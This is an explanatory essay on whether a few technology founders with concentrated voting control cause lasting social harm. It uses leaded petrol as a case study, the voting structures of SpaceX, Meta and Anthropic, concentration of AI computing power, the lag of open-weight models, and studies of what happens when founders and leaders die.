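# Do a few powerful founders cause lasting social harm? Speed, control and transformative technology

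## What does the question ask, and what would count as lasting harm?

A few founders still run technology companies that have become central to public life. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which launches more rockets than any other company. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Critics argue that these founders push out powerful technology faster than society can cope with it, and that the damage will last. Defenders reply that founders take risks that committees refuse, and that everyone else shares in the results.

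Founder control is a founder's ability to decide what a company does even when other owners, directors or staff object. A chief executive whom the board can dismiss at any time does not have it. One common way to get it is through dual-class shares, in which some shares carry more votes than others, so a founder can own a minority of the company and still win every shareholder vote.

A transformative technology is one that could change the economy or the balance of power about as much as industrialisation did. Advanced AI is the leading candidate. Social media and cheap rockets are weaker candidates, but they have existed long enough that we can already see some of their effects.

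People use "concentration" for two different things. Concentration between companies means that few companies hold the leading capability, and concentration within a company means that few people decide what it does with its capability. A monopoly run by a large, divided board has mostly the first kind, while ten rival firms, each controlled by its founder, have mostly the second. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction about the consolidation of capital, which can mean larger pools of money or more concentrated power to direct them, and argues that AI could increase both.

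### Five claims

The worry about founders bundles together five claims, and each needs its own support:

1. The control claim: a few people hold control of the technology.
2. The choice claim: their personal choices change outcomes.
3. The harm claim: the outcomes are harmful on balance.
4. The duration claim: the harm lasts.
5. The cause claim: concentrated control, rather than the technology or its speed, is what makes the harm happen or last.

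Founder control, consequential choices and lasting harm don't necessarily occur together. A founder might hold every vote but do only what any competent manager with the same rivals would have done. A founder's choices might matter a great deal and still be good. A harm might be severe but pass within a few years, or last for generations but have nothing to do with who owned the company.

The claim that founders' control causes the harm matters most for deciding what to do. If it is false, taking votes away from founders would not reduce the harm. The claim has two parts, because control might do nothing to start a harm but do a lot to prolong it.

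Lasting harm here means a loss to people's welfare or freedom that continues after its cause has stopped, or that people can reverse only with great effort or sacrifice. The definition includes freedom to allow for the view that domination, being subject to another's power to interfere at will, is a loss even if nobody uses that power. Lasting harm need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI catastrophes. It argues that recovery may still be possible after a severe disaster, and that a society's failure to recover by a chosen date does not prove that it never can. A claim that harm is permanent needs a reason why recovery is impossible.

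Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard to change, even if most people want to change it. Path dependence is a broader idea that covers any case in which past decisions constrain present ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses "lock-in" only for the processes that make a particular choice hard to reverse once it is established, and *Expert Assessment* (2025) treats it as the stricter form of path dependence, in which an earlier choice makes the alternatives unattainable. Lock-in can be harmless, as with the side of the road a country drives on. Extreme power concentration means that a very small group makes nearly all the decisions that matter for society's future. It would be the worst kind of lock-in if nobody could dislodge the group.

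### Three tests for an alleged harm

To judge whether lasting harm was caused, we first have to ask what would have happened without the founder, the speed or the concentration of control, and the answer depends heavily on which of these we remove. If a founder had been absent but the rivals, customers and science had remained, something similar might well have arrived a year or two later. Removing the technology itself would mean comparing our world with a very different one. Arguments about founders often switch between these two comparisons.

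The next question is who gains and who loses. The total effect can look acceptable even when one group gains and another loses, perhaps decades later. Reporting the effects on each group separately does not settle how to weigh one group against another, but it helps readers avoid mistaking a large transfer for a small net loss.

The last test is how hard the harm would be to undo. Undoing it means both stopping the cause and repairing the damage already done, and one can be much harder than the other.

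### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a good case on which to try the tests, although it is not a transformative technology. Its use on the roads has ended, researchers have estimated the losses it caused, and no founder dominated it.

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors' laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, costing a penny, stopped a gallon of petrol from causing knock, the mistimed combustion that limits an engine's power. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, follows the story through company archives. Sales of the additive began in February 1923, and in 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, together with the chemical company DuPont, formed the Ethyl Corporation to market it. Charles Kettering, General Motors' vice president for research, and Thomas Midgley, who led the work under him, were the venture's public faces, but neither man controlled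 it.

Scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT warned Kettering and Midgley about the additive before the controversy became public, and the US Public Health Service asked whether it might be a serious menace to health. Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter seriously, although nobody had yet collected any experimental data. In October 1924 five workers at Standard's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, died within a week after going violently insane. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. In January 1926 a federal committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, and asked that research continue. For the next forty years most of that research came from a laboratory that the lead industry funded and Ethyl's medical director ran. *'Gift of God'*, by the historians Rosner and Markowitz, describes pressure on officials and scientists to play down the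 hazard in order to protect the oil and car industries.

Without leaded petrol, the world would most likely have had much the same cars and far less lead. Ethyl's partners told the government in 1925 that no substitute existed, but Kovarik shows that they knew this was false. General Motors had studied alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916, and a blend of 10 to 20 per cent worked as well as lead. Standard was selling a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington, which one of its executives privately rated equal or superior to the leaded product. Other historians have taken the industry's word that lead was necessary. The archives seem to refute the claim that nothing else worked, but it is less clear from them whether alcohol or benzene could have supplied every filling station at a similar price. Benzene is also toxic.

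That answers the question for the additive. The answer is less clear for the people involved, because chemists had known about the compound for years and another laboratory might have tried it if Midgley never had.

The gains went first to the companies. In 1923 Midgley expected about $36 million a year from a fifth of the market, and within a decade profits were ten times that. Motorists got smoother engines, but compared with using the substitutes, they gained at most a somewhat cheaper gallon.

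The losses fell on children. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) uses blood tests of 11,616 young children from national surveys between 1976 and 2016, and estimates earlier levels, back to 1940, from petrol consumption. It estimates that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had childhood blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre, the threshold for clinical concern that year. Based on a known relationship between blood lead and IQ, it puts the total loss at 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person, and 5.9 per person among those born between 1966 and 1970. In the late 1970s, Black children aged three to five averaged 20.8 micrograms per decilitre, compared with 14.9 for white children. The figures before 1976 are predictions rather than measurements, and a blood test cannot distinguish lead from petrol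 from lead from paint or pipes, although petrol was the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The harm outside the United States is harder to estimate. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes millions of premature deaths worldwide to lead in fuel.

Ending the sale of leaded petrol for cars worldwide took half a century from the first serious regulation. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 pushed carmakers towards catalytic converters, which lead ruins, and the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a phase-down of lead in petrol in 1973. Ethyl sued, winning before a panel of judges in 1974 but losing before the full court in 1976. The final US ban on road use took effect in 1996. Makers of the additive also fought regulation in other countries. According to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, the manufacturer Octel ran newspaper advertisements in New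 Zealand under the heading "Unleaded petrol and cancer".

In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. The UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) describes its campaign against the fuel, which had to pay for refinery upgrades and overcome resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers before Algeria, the last country to sell it for road use, stopped in July 2021. Light aircraft still emit lead, as *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* discusses.

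After the lead was removed, the average level in young American children fell quickly, from 16.5 micrograms in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. But lead remains in city soils, and the deficits in people who grew up with it largely persist. McFarland and colleagues project that Americans will still be missing 709 million IQ points in 2030, and that total is shrinking mainly because the people affected are dying. Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged american mental health* (2024) reports that the same researchers have since estimated a lifelong burden on mental health. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* also points to a link with memory problems half a century later, though the evidence for this comes from a conference abstract.

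Leaded petrol meets both halves of the definition of lasting harm, and no founder controlled it, so a harm can evidently last for decades without a dominant founder. The lead content of American petrol peaked eleven years after General Motors and Standard sold Ethyl to a small group of investors in 1962.

Concentration probably helped the harm to last, because a handful of companies controlled the additive and little more than one laboratory controlled the science. Speed also played a part, and here the hurry came from rivalry. In 1923 Irénée du Pont told a colleague to treat production like a war order, because each day saved was a day's advantage over competitors. We cannot learn from one case without a founder whether a founder would have ended the business sooner or kept it going longer.

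It is also unclear how much of the delay was lock-in. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts that the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in April 1925 that leaded petrol would be nearly universal "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". For the next forty years, few people asked for change, because few knew of any reason to. Leaded petrol persisted in that period through ignorance, and the remedy for ignorance is independent research. The refineries, lawsuits and lobbying of the later decades look much more like lock-in.

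### Why the claims run together, and what would separate them

Public statements about founders often make more than one claim. António Guterres, in *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (2026), said that the future of AI cannot be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", a phrase that covers control and personal choice and suggests harm. The economist and Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, whom Le Moel interviewed for *Are tech billionaires hijacking our future?* (2024), questioned giving so much power to a small number of men, and warned that the public would get those men's vision of the future, pursued for their own wealth. Some insiders raise the concern too. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reports Altman's worries that a handful of companies or people will end up in control of AI, and that fear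 of the technology could lead people to trade away liberty for safety. Altman, however, is a chief executive in a dispute with a rival over regulation, and has his own reasons for raising the concern.

Researchers also combine these claims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that concentration of power through AI infrastructure will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established", and supports this largely by observing that few companies can afford to train leading models. That observation is evidence for the claim about control, but the claim about duration needs more evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines its category for centralised power as concentration that leads to unfair distribution and greater inequality. Experts who expect the concentration but doubt the inequality have no clear way to record that opinion.

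There is a sound reason to link the claims. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes up Zingales's 2017 argument that a firm which dominates its market can afford political influence and has good reason to want it, and that this influence then helps protect its dominance. If this happens, control does make lasting harm more likely. But the argument is a hypothesis about a chain of causes, and evidence for one link is not evidence for the rest. The claims also get linked by coincidence, because founder control, new technology and rapid growth tend to occur in the same companies at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which did the damage.

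The claims therefore need different kinds of evidence. For control, the relevant facts are voting rights, company charters, who can dismiss whom, and market shares. *Artificial Intelligence* measures concentration at each layer of the AI supply chain and finds that it rises further upstream, towards the inputs that model-builders depend on. This is good evidence about concentration between companies, but it doesn't show who makes the decisions inside them.

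The effect of a founder's personal choices is easiest to judge when the founder overrode objections or left suddenly, or when rivals in much the same position chose differently. Fame is a poor guide to that effect, because founders get credit and blame for much that would have happened anyway.

Testing the claim of lasting harm requires measures of welfare that count gains as well as losses. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that control over computing, data and distribution can support innovation and spread advanced tools widely, but can also create dependencies that workers, smaller firms and governments struggle to escape. It acknowledges that these mechanisms don't make violations of rights inevitable.

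Researchers can establish how long a harm lasts by following people after its cause has stopped, as they did for lead using the blood surveys. It is too early to do this for AI, so researchers can at most describe what would prevent a harm from being reversed.

The causal claim is the hardest to test because it requires comparing cases where control varies but the technology and its speed stay roughly the same. The role of speed also needs a separate check. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards may still be adequate when new capabilities arrive faster than society can respond, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. Leaded petrol is a case of lasting harm without a founder. A fair comparison also needs cases with founders, including those whose companies did little damage and whom critics have no reason to mention.

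## How much control do a few founders hold today?

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. A founder who wins every shareholder vote can replace any director who objects, so the best evidence of founder control is usually the share of votes the founder holds. US law requires companies to disclose who holds the votes before they sell shares to the public, and SpaceX and Anthropic both made these disclosures in 2026.

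### How a minority owner gets most of the votes

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 10, which carry ten votes each, and investors own the other 90, which carry one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but casts 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%.

The percentage of shares a founder needs to outvote everyone else depends on the ratio of votes between the two share classes. At ten votes to one, a founder needs about 9.1% of all shares, at twenty to one about 4.8%, and at a hundred to one about 1%. Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches new listings, reports that most dual-class companies use ten to one and that more extreme ones use twenty to one. The renewable energy company TerraForm Global used a hundred to one when it listed in 2015.

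A founder can lose this kind of majority when the company issues new shares. If the company in the example raises money by selling 10 more ordinary shares, the founder has exactly half the votes and can no longer win alone. A company can prevent this by selling shares that carry no vote, as the social media company Snap did in 2017. It can also give the founder a fixed percentage of the votes, however many shares it issues, as Anthropic has done.

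Critics of dual-class shares object to the "wedge", the gap between a founder's share of the votes and share of the equity. A founder with 60% of the votes and 13% of the shares decides how to spend the company's money but bears only 13 cents of each dollar it loses. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, reply that the critics have misread their own theory. The theory goes back to a 1932 book by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who worried about companies whose many small shareholders were each too weak to supervise a hired manager who owned no stock. A controlling founder can do that supervising. This reply is fair when the founder oversees a hired manager, but at SpaceX and Meta the founder is the manager, and the other shareholders are about as powerless as the ones Berle and Means described.

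### Who holds the votes

SpaceX listed in June 2026 with two classes of shares, and each Class B share carries ten times the votes of a Class A share. Before the sale, Elon Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of all votes, as investingLive (2026) reported from the company's first filing. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes after the sale at about 82.4%, nearly all of it from Class B. He owns less than half of the equity. A letter from fund overseers, covered by Fortune (2026), estimated his stake at 42%.

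Musk would keep much of this control even if he sold a lot of stock. In a letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to a rule that lets Class B holders elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists (CII, 2026). Musk could therefore lose his majority of the total vote and still choose most of the board, provided he held most of Class B. Only Class B holders can vote to remove him as chief executive or chairman, so, as Fortune noted, nobody can dismiss him without his vote.

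SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, and xAI had bought the social network X the year before. Musk's votes therefore let him choose the directors of a company that launches rockets, develops frontier AI and runs a large social platform.

In early 2024, when Musk owned 13% of Tesla, he wrote that he wanted about 25% of its votes: "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned." At SpaceX, he has so much control that he can't be overturned. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) quotes Musk's 2024 remark and reports that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls about 60% of its votes. These figures are consistent with each other, since Zuckerberg would cast 59.9% of the votes if all of his shares carried ten votes and everyone else's carried one.

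Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, hold enough supervoting shares in its parent company, Alphabet, to outvote the other shareholders together, but neither can do so alone. In 2012 Google announced a new class of non-voting stock that protected their majority from dilution. A hired chief executive runs the company, so Page and Brin act, at least in principle, as the strong owners Sonnenfeld and Tian have in mind.

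Anthropic's seven co-founders get their votes through a single Class F share, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October. The share belongs to a separate company that the co-founders own together, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits. Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and split the remaining 49.9% with the other Class A holders. Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, hold Class N shares, which have almost no voting rights.

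Issuing new stock cannot dilute the Class F share, and its votes do not depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of them holds about 240 million Class A shares, which works out at roughly a tenth of the company for the whole group. The votes from those shares probably lift the founders' combined total to 55% or more for now. If they keep their pledge, they will lose most of these extra votes but keep the 50.1% that comes with the Class F share.

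A majority of the seven co-founders must also agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they don't, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders decide. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. On a plain reading of these rules, four co-founders acting together can win most shareholder votes, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot win one without his colleagues. He has less personal control than Musk or Zuckerberg, although the founders as a group are almost as secure.

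A trust with no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the directors, so the Class F share doesn't carry the right to choose the whole board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) still expects the founders to run the company indefinitely. He reads the rules as allowing them to overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

Sam Altman has no votes of this kind at OpenAI. A non-profit foundation appoints the directors, who can dismiss him. An earlier board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. He lacks founder control as defined here, but the episode showed that a chief executive without it can still be very hard to remove. Unlike Musk, whose votes nobody can take away, Altman depends for his power on the support of staff and investors, who could withdraw it at any time.

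Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, follows five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Eleven founders hold special voting shares in four of these developers or their parent companies: seven at Anthropic, two at Alphabet, and Zuckerberg and Musk.

### How common these arrangements have become

The finance professor Jay Ritter has counted dual-class listings in the United States back to 1980. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) found that 37 of the 90 companies that listed in 2025 (41.1%) had more than one class of share, compared with 10.3% over the whole period. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 had more than one class in 2025, up from one of 48 in 2006.

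A single year's count is small, and much of the latest jump came from outside technology, where companies with unequal voting rights rose from 10 of 58 listings in 2024 to 22 of 59 in 2025. But the longer trend also appears in a separate database, introduced in the survey *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, where companies that give some shares extra votes made up roughly a tenth of new listings in 2000 and just over a third in 2025.

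Founders account for much of the growth in dual-class companies. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that the percentage of founder-controlled dual-class firms doubled from 1994–2005 to 2006–2019. Some dual-class companies are controlled by other shareholders, as the restaurant chain Chipotle was by McDonald's when it listed.

Investors accept these terms voluntarily, which is part of the case for allowing them. But Renaissance Capital observes that dual-class shares are easier to sell in a booming market, and Ritter's figures for technology fit this, with 56 such listings in the boom of 2021 and three in 2022. A founder who lists during a boom can therefore keep the extra votes long after it ends. Whether shareholders lose is a separate question from whether society does, since people who never bought shares had no say in the terms.

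### Is the industry itself concentrated?

Founders and their lawyers design voting structures deliberately, but Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has described the rise of the leading AI companies as closer to luck. In a February 2026 interview, he said there was "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading them (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). He was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident".

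Luck may well explain why these particular people lead the industry, but the rising cost of competing better explains why there are so few of them. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A newcomer with equally good ideas would need a similar sum. The Class F share, created eight months after Amodei's remark, was also deliberate rather than a matter of luck.

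Concentration between companies is clearest in the ownership of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, with Google owning the most. Only two of the five, Google's parent and Meta, give their founders extra votes, so founder control is not strongest where the industry is most concentrated.

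Use of computing power is less concentrated. OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Anthropic's founders may be secure against their shareholders, but they depend for computing power on Amazon and Google, which also sell their own AI.

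Owning the chips does not guarantee the stronger position either. The research firm SemiAnalysis says Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its chips and kept no right to take them back, which left Google short of computing power for its own models. SemiAnalysis ranked Google fifth among AI developers in July, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the analysis. Google has since released Gemini 4 and is again among the leaders.

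These shares of computing power could also change quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, roughly three-fifths of all capacity is less than a year old, so a company's share depends mostly on what it bought recently. A rival could overtake the current leaders within a few years, but it would need tens of billions of dollars. Computing power is more concentrated by country than by company. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so most of it is within reach of one government.

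Revenue also points to concentration. In July, SemiAnalysis described OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly, a market with two dominant sellers, because both were adding revenue at about the same pace and well ahead of the rest. Revenue growth is a weaker measure of concentration than market share. Google and Meta use AI inside search, advertising and social media, and it is hard to say how much of that income comes from AI. The two firms in a duopoly can also compete fiercely with each other. The same report mentioned Meta as a possible third dominant seller.

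### How far behind are the models that anyone can use?

Some companies publish open-weight AI models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once released, such a model cannot effectively be withdrawn. If open-weight models remain nearly as capable as the best closed ones, no founder can keep a given capability to themselves for long.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index that combines several tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had since raised the record to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177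 days behind.

These gaps have not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release. A gap also grows each day until the next open-weight release, so Kimi's grew from 64 days to 93 in a month.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between closed and open-weight models at about four months, based on how long a task each can complete. It also reports that on 1 September closed models held the first four places on a widely used index and open-weight models held the next four. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by three points and cost 60% as much. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap in cybersecurity, where a lead brings power over other people's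 systems as well as income.

Customers are using the open-weight alternatives. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the best of them can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. By August one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing twice as much text a day as OpenAI's service for developers had in March. This shows demand on a comparable scale, but it doesn't prove that open-weight models have overtaken OpenAI, because the figures are five months apart in a fast-growing market.

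The three-month lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones is good evidence that companies face competition for ordinary buyers. A company that raised its prices sharply would lose customers to an open-weight model that is nearly as good and that no founder can withdraw. The lag is weaker evidence that founders hold little power, because three months may matter a great deal to a company that uses its best model to build the next one, even if it matters little to a firm that wants help with its accounts. Users of open-weight models also still depend on the owners of computing power, since anyone who runs a large model must buy or rent the chips.

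The lag also leaves out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. While a company keeps a stronger model to itself, the people who control the company decide who may use it and for what, and outsiders cannot tell how large the lead is.

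## Do individual founders change how a technology turns out, and who gains from it?

One old view is that it hardly matters who founds a technology company, because someone else would soon have done much the same. The main evidence is simultaneous invention, in which people working separately make the same discovery at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both worked out calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and argued that an invention becomes likely once its ingredients exist and enough capable people want it.

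The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that simultaneous discovery was the normal case. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would have had several discoverers if the others had not stopped work when they heard the news. But he thought some scientists were harder to replace than others. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber found that other scientists had independently made at least 32 of Lord Kelvin's discoveries, and Merton concluded that a genius does work that would otherwise take many people. On this account, losing a genius delays discoveries but doesn't change which ones are eventually made.

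A list of inventions that more than one person made independently is weak evidence that all inventions are inevitable, because nobody can list the inventions that no one made. It is even weaker evidence about founders, who often aren't inventors. Musk did not invent the rocket, and Zuckerberg did not invent the social network. Founders decide how fast to release a product, who may use it, what it costs and which risks to accept, so two people who invented the same telephone could run very different telephone companies.

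Historians have had the same argument about rulers, and *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) describes its extremes. Tolstoy saw famous leaders as labels that people attach to events nobody controls, while Thomas Carlyle thought a few individuals made history. Max Weber thought individuals could matter a great deal, but only where institutions and custom didn't constrain them. If Weber was right, founders should matter more when nobody can overrule them.

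### What happens when the person dies

Comparing a company before and after its founder leaves can mislead, because founders often leave when things are going badly. Deaths from illness or accident avoid most of this problem, because their timing has little to do with how the company is doing. A lasting change after such a death is probably due to losing the founder.

Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide applied this idea to start-ups in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022). They used Norwegian tax records on 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and defined an entrepreneur as anyone who owned at least 10% of a firm at the start, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*. Nearly 1,500 of these entrepreneurs died. The deaths harmed small start-ups mainly by causing them to close and larger ones mostly by slowing their growth,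 cutting the larger firms' sales by about 60% on average.

An earlier version of the study, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), used a smaller sample with 205 deaths of majority owners. The researchers matched each of these firms with a similar one that started in the same year and whose owner lived. The firms that lost their owners showed no sign of recovering after four or five years, although the researchers had expected only a temporary dip. Losing any boss can disrupt a young firm, so they also compared the deaths of founder chief executives with those of hired ones. The founders' deaths did much more damage, which suggests that disruption alone doesn't explain the result.

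These findings are hard to apply to a company like Meta. Most of the Norwegian firms were tiny. In the earlier version, a firm with five to eight employees was in the second-largest fifth, and the largest fifth showed no detectable effect, perhaps because the firms in it varied so much. The effect was also weaker in firms more than seven years old, although the later version still found a serious setback in firms older than eight. Becker and Hvide cite contrary evidence from listed companies. In a 1985 study of 53 American companies, share prices tended to fall when a chief executive died, but to rise when the chief executive was also the founder. Investors apparently thought these companies were worth more without their founders, or at least that somebody could now buy them.

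Some start-ups would probably do better if they replaced their founders sooner. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied venture-backed American start-ups. Those that replaced their founders did worse, but investors may mainly replace founders at companies that are already in trouble. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which affect how easily a start-up can hire an outside executive. After this adjustment, replacing founders appeared to improve performance.

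The two findings are compatible. Death removes founders roughly at random, whereas investors choose which founders to replace and may be fairly good at it. So the average founder can be valuable to a young company even though some founders are holding theirs back. This is a problem for founder control, which protects both kinds of founder from being replaced.

Jones and Olken used the same method on national leaders. They found 57 who died in office between 1945 and 2000 from natural causes or accidents, and compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. If leaders make no difference, growth should change no more around these deaths than it does at other times.

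The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose growth varies from year to year with variance σ², for reasons unrelated to the leader. An average over T years then has variance σ²/T, so the difference between the averages before and after a death has variance 2σ²/T. Now suppose that leaders differ in quality, and that one standard deviation of quality adds θ to annual growth. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, this adds 2θ² to the variance. The ratio of the total variance to the variance from chance alone is

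J = 1 + Tθ²/σ²

Jones and Olken found J = 1.312 with T = 5 and σ of about 0.06, which makes θ about 0.015. A leader one standard deviation better than another therefore raises annual growth by roughly 1.5 percentage points, a very large effect if it lasts.

On average, economic growth barely changed after a national leader died. Some countries did much better, such as China, where annual growth rose from 1.7% to 5.9% after Mao's death, and others did worse. Autocrats accounted for these changes, with an effect of 2.1 percentage points a year, and the effect was strongest among those who ruled without political parties or a legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect.

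These results fit Weber's view. By analogy, a founder whom nobody can overrule should make a company's results more extreme, both good and bad, but not necessarily better on average. The analogy is loose, since customers can leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a country.

Showing that leaders matter is also much easier than telling which ones are good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual national leaders and found that few were statistically significant. Founders are no easier to judge, because even when a company has done well for twenty years, we can't see how it would have done under someone else.

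Neither study looks at how a dominant person affects everyone else in a field, a question closer to the worry about founders. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines this in the life sciences. Of the 12,935 elite researchers it covers, 452 died while still active between 1975 and 2003. The paper compares 3,076 small research fields in which these researchers had worked to about 31,000 similar fields whose elite researchers lived.

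After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Total output hardly changed. The newcomers' work was unusually influential. The number of their papers among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter didn't rise. They brought in more recent ideas from elsewhere, and most had done little work in the field while the star was alive.

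The stars don't seem to have blocked outsiders on purpose. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal research grants, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge somebody so eminent, and more of them arrived after the death of a more eminent star. A famous founder might deter rivals in the same way. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that research consolidates into a few large teams. Frontier AI looks more like particle physics in this respect.

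The strong version of the replaceability view is hard to defend after these studies, because individuals affect how fast an organisation grows and which direction a field takes. It is less clear whether society gains. When a Norwegian start-up lost 60% of its sales, its customers presumably bought most of what they needed from someone else, so the loss to Norway was much smaller than the loss to the firm. Similarly, the newcomers to the fields of star scientists who had died published no more in total than before, because they had moved from other subjects.

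Azoulay and colleagues call the effect on welfare ambiguous partly because a gatekeeper may help a young field settle on shared methods, and the prospect of controlling a field may persuade people to take risks. Defenders of dual-class shares say much the same about founders.

### Do shareholders do better under founder control?

Ritter compared the stock returns of companies that listed in the United States between 1980 and 2024, over their first three years on the market, with those of established companies of similar size and book-to-market ratio. On average, the 309 dual-class technology companies beat their matches by 18.6 percentage points, while the 3,025 single-class ones trailed theirs by 2.4. Outside technology, share structure made little difference, with dual-class companies trailing by 12.1 points and single-class ones by 13.8.

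These differences are large for technology, but they don't prove that the extra votes made the companies do better. Founders are more able to insist on keeping control when investors are eager to buy shares, so success may explain the votes. The two groups also come from different periods. By Ritter's counts, nearly half of the dual-class technology listings happened in 2015 or later, compared with about 7% of the single-class ones. Matching companies with others from the same years partly solves this problem. Ritter also reports averages, which a few enormous successes can raise a lot.

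Share returns can also fail to reflect the cost of a founder's control, because they measure how a company did compared with what investors expected. If investors correctly predict that a founder's control will cost a company a tenth of its value, they pay a tenth less for the shares and then earn an ordinary return.

This may help explain why, as Reddy found in *More than Meets the Eye*, the market generally values dual-class companies below similar companies with one vote per share, even though the dual-class companies' operating performance and returns are as good and often better. Reddy concludes that policymakers shouldn't presume that the structure harms outside shareholders. Operating performance is better evidence for this than returns, because it doesn't depend on what investors paid.

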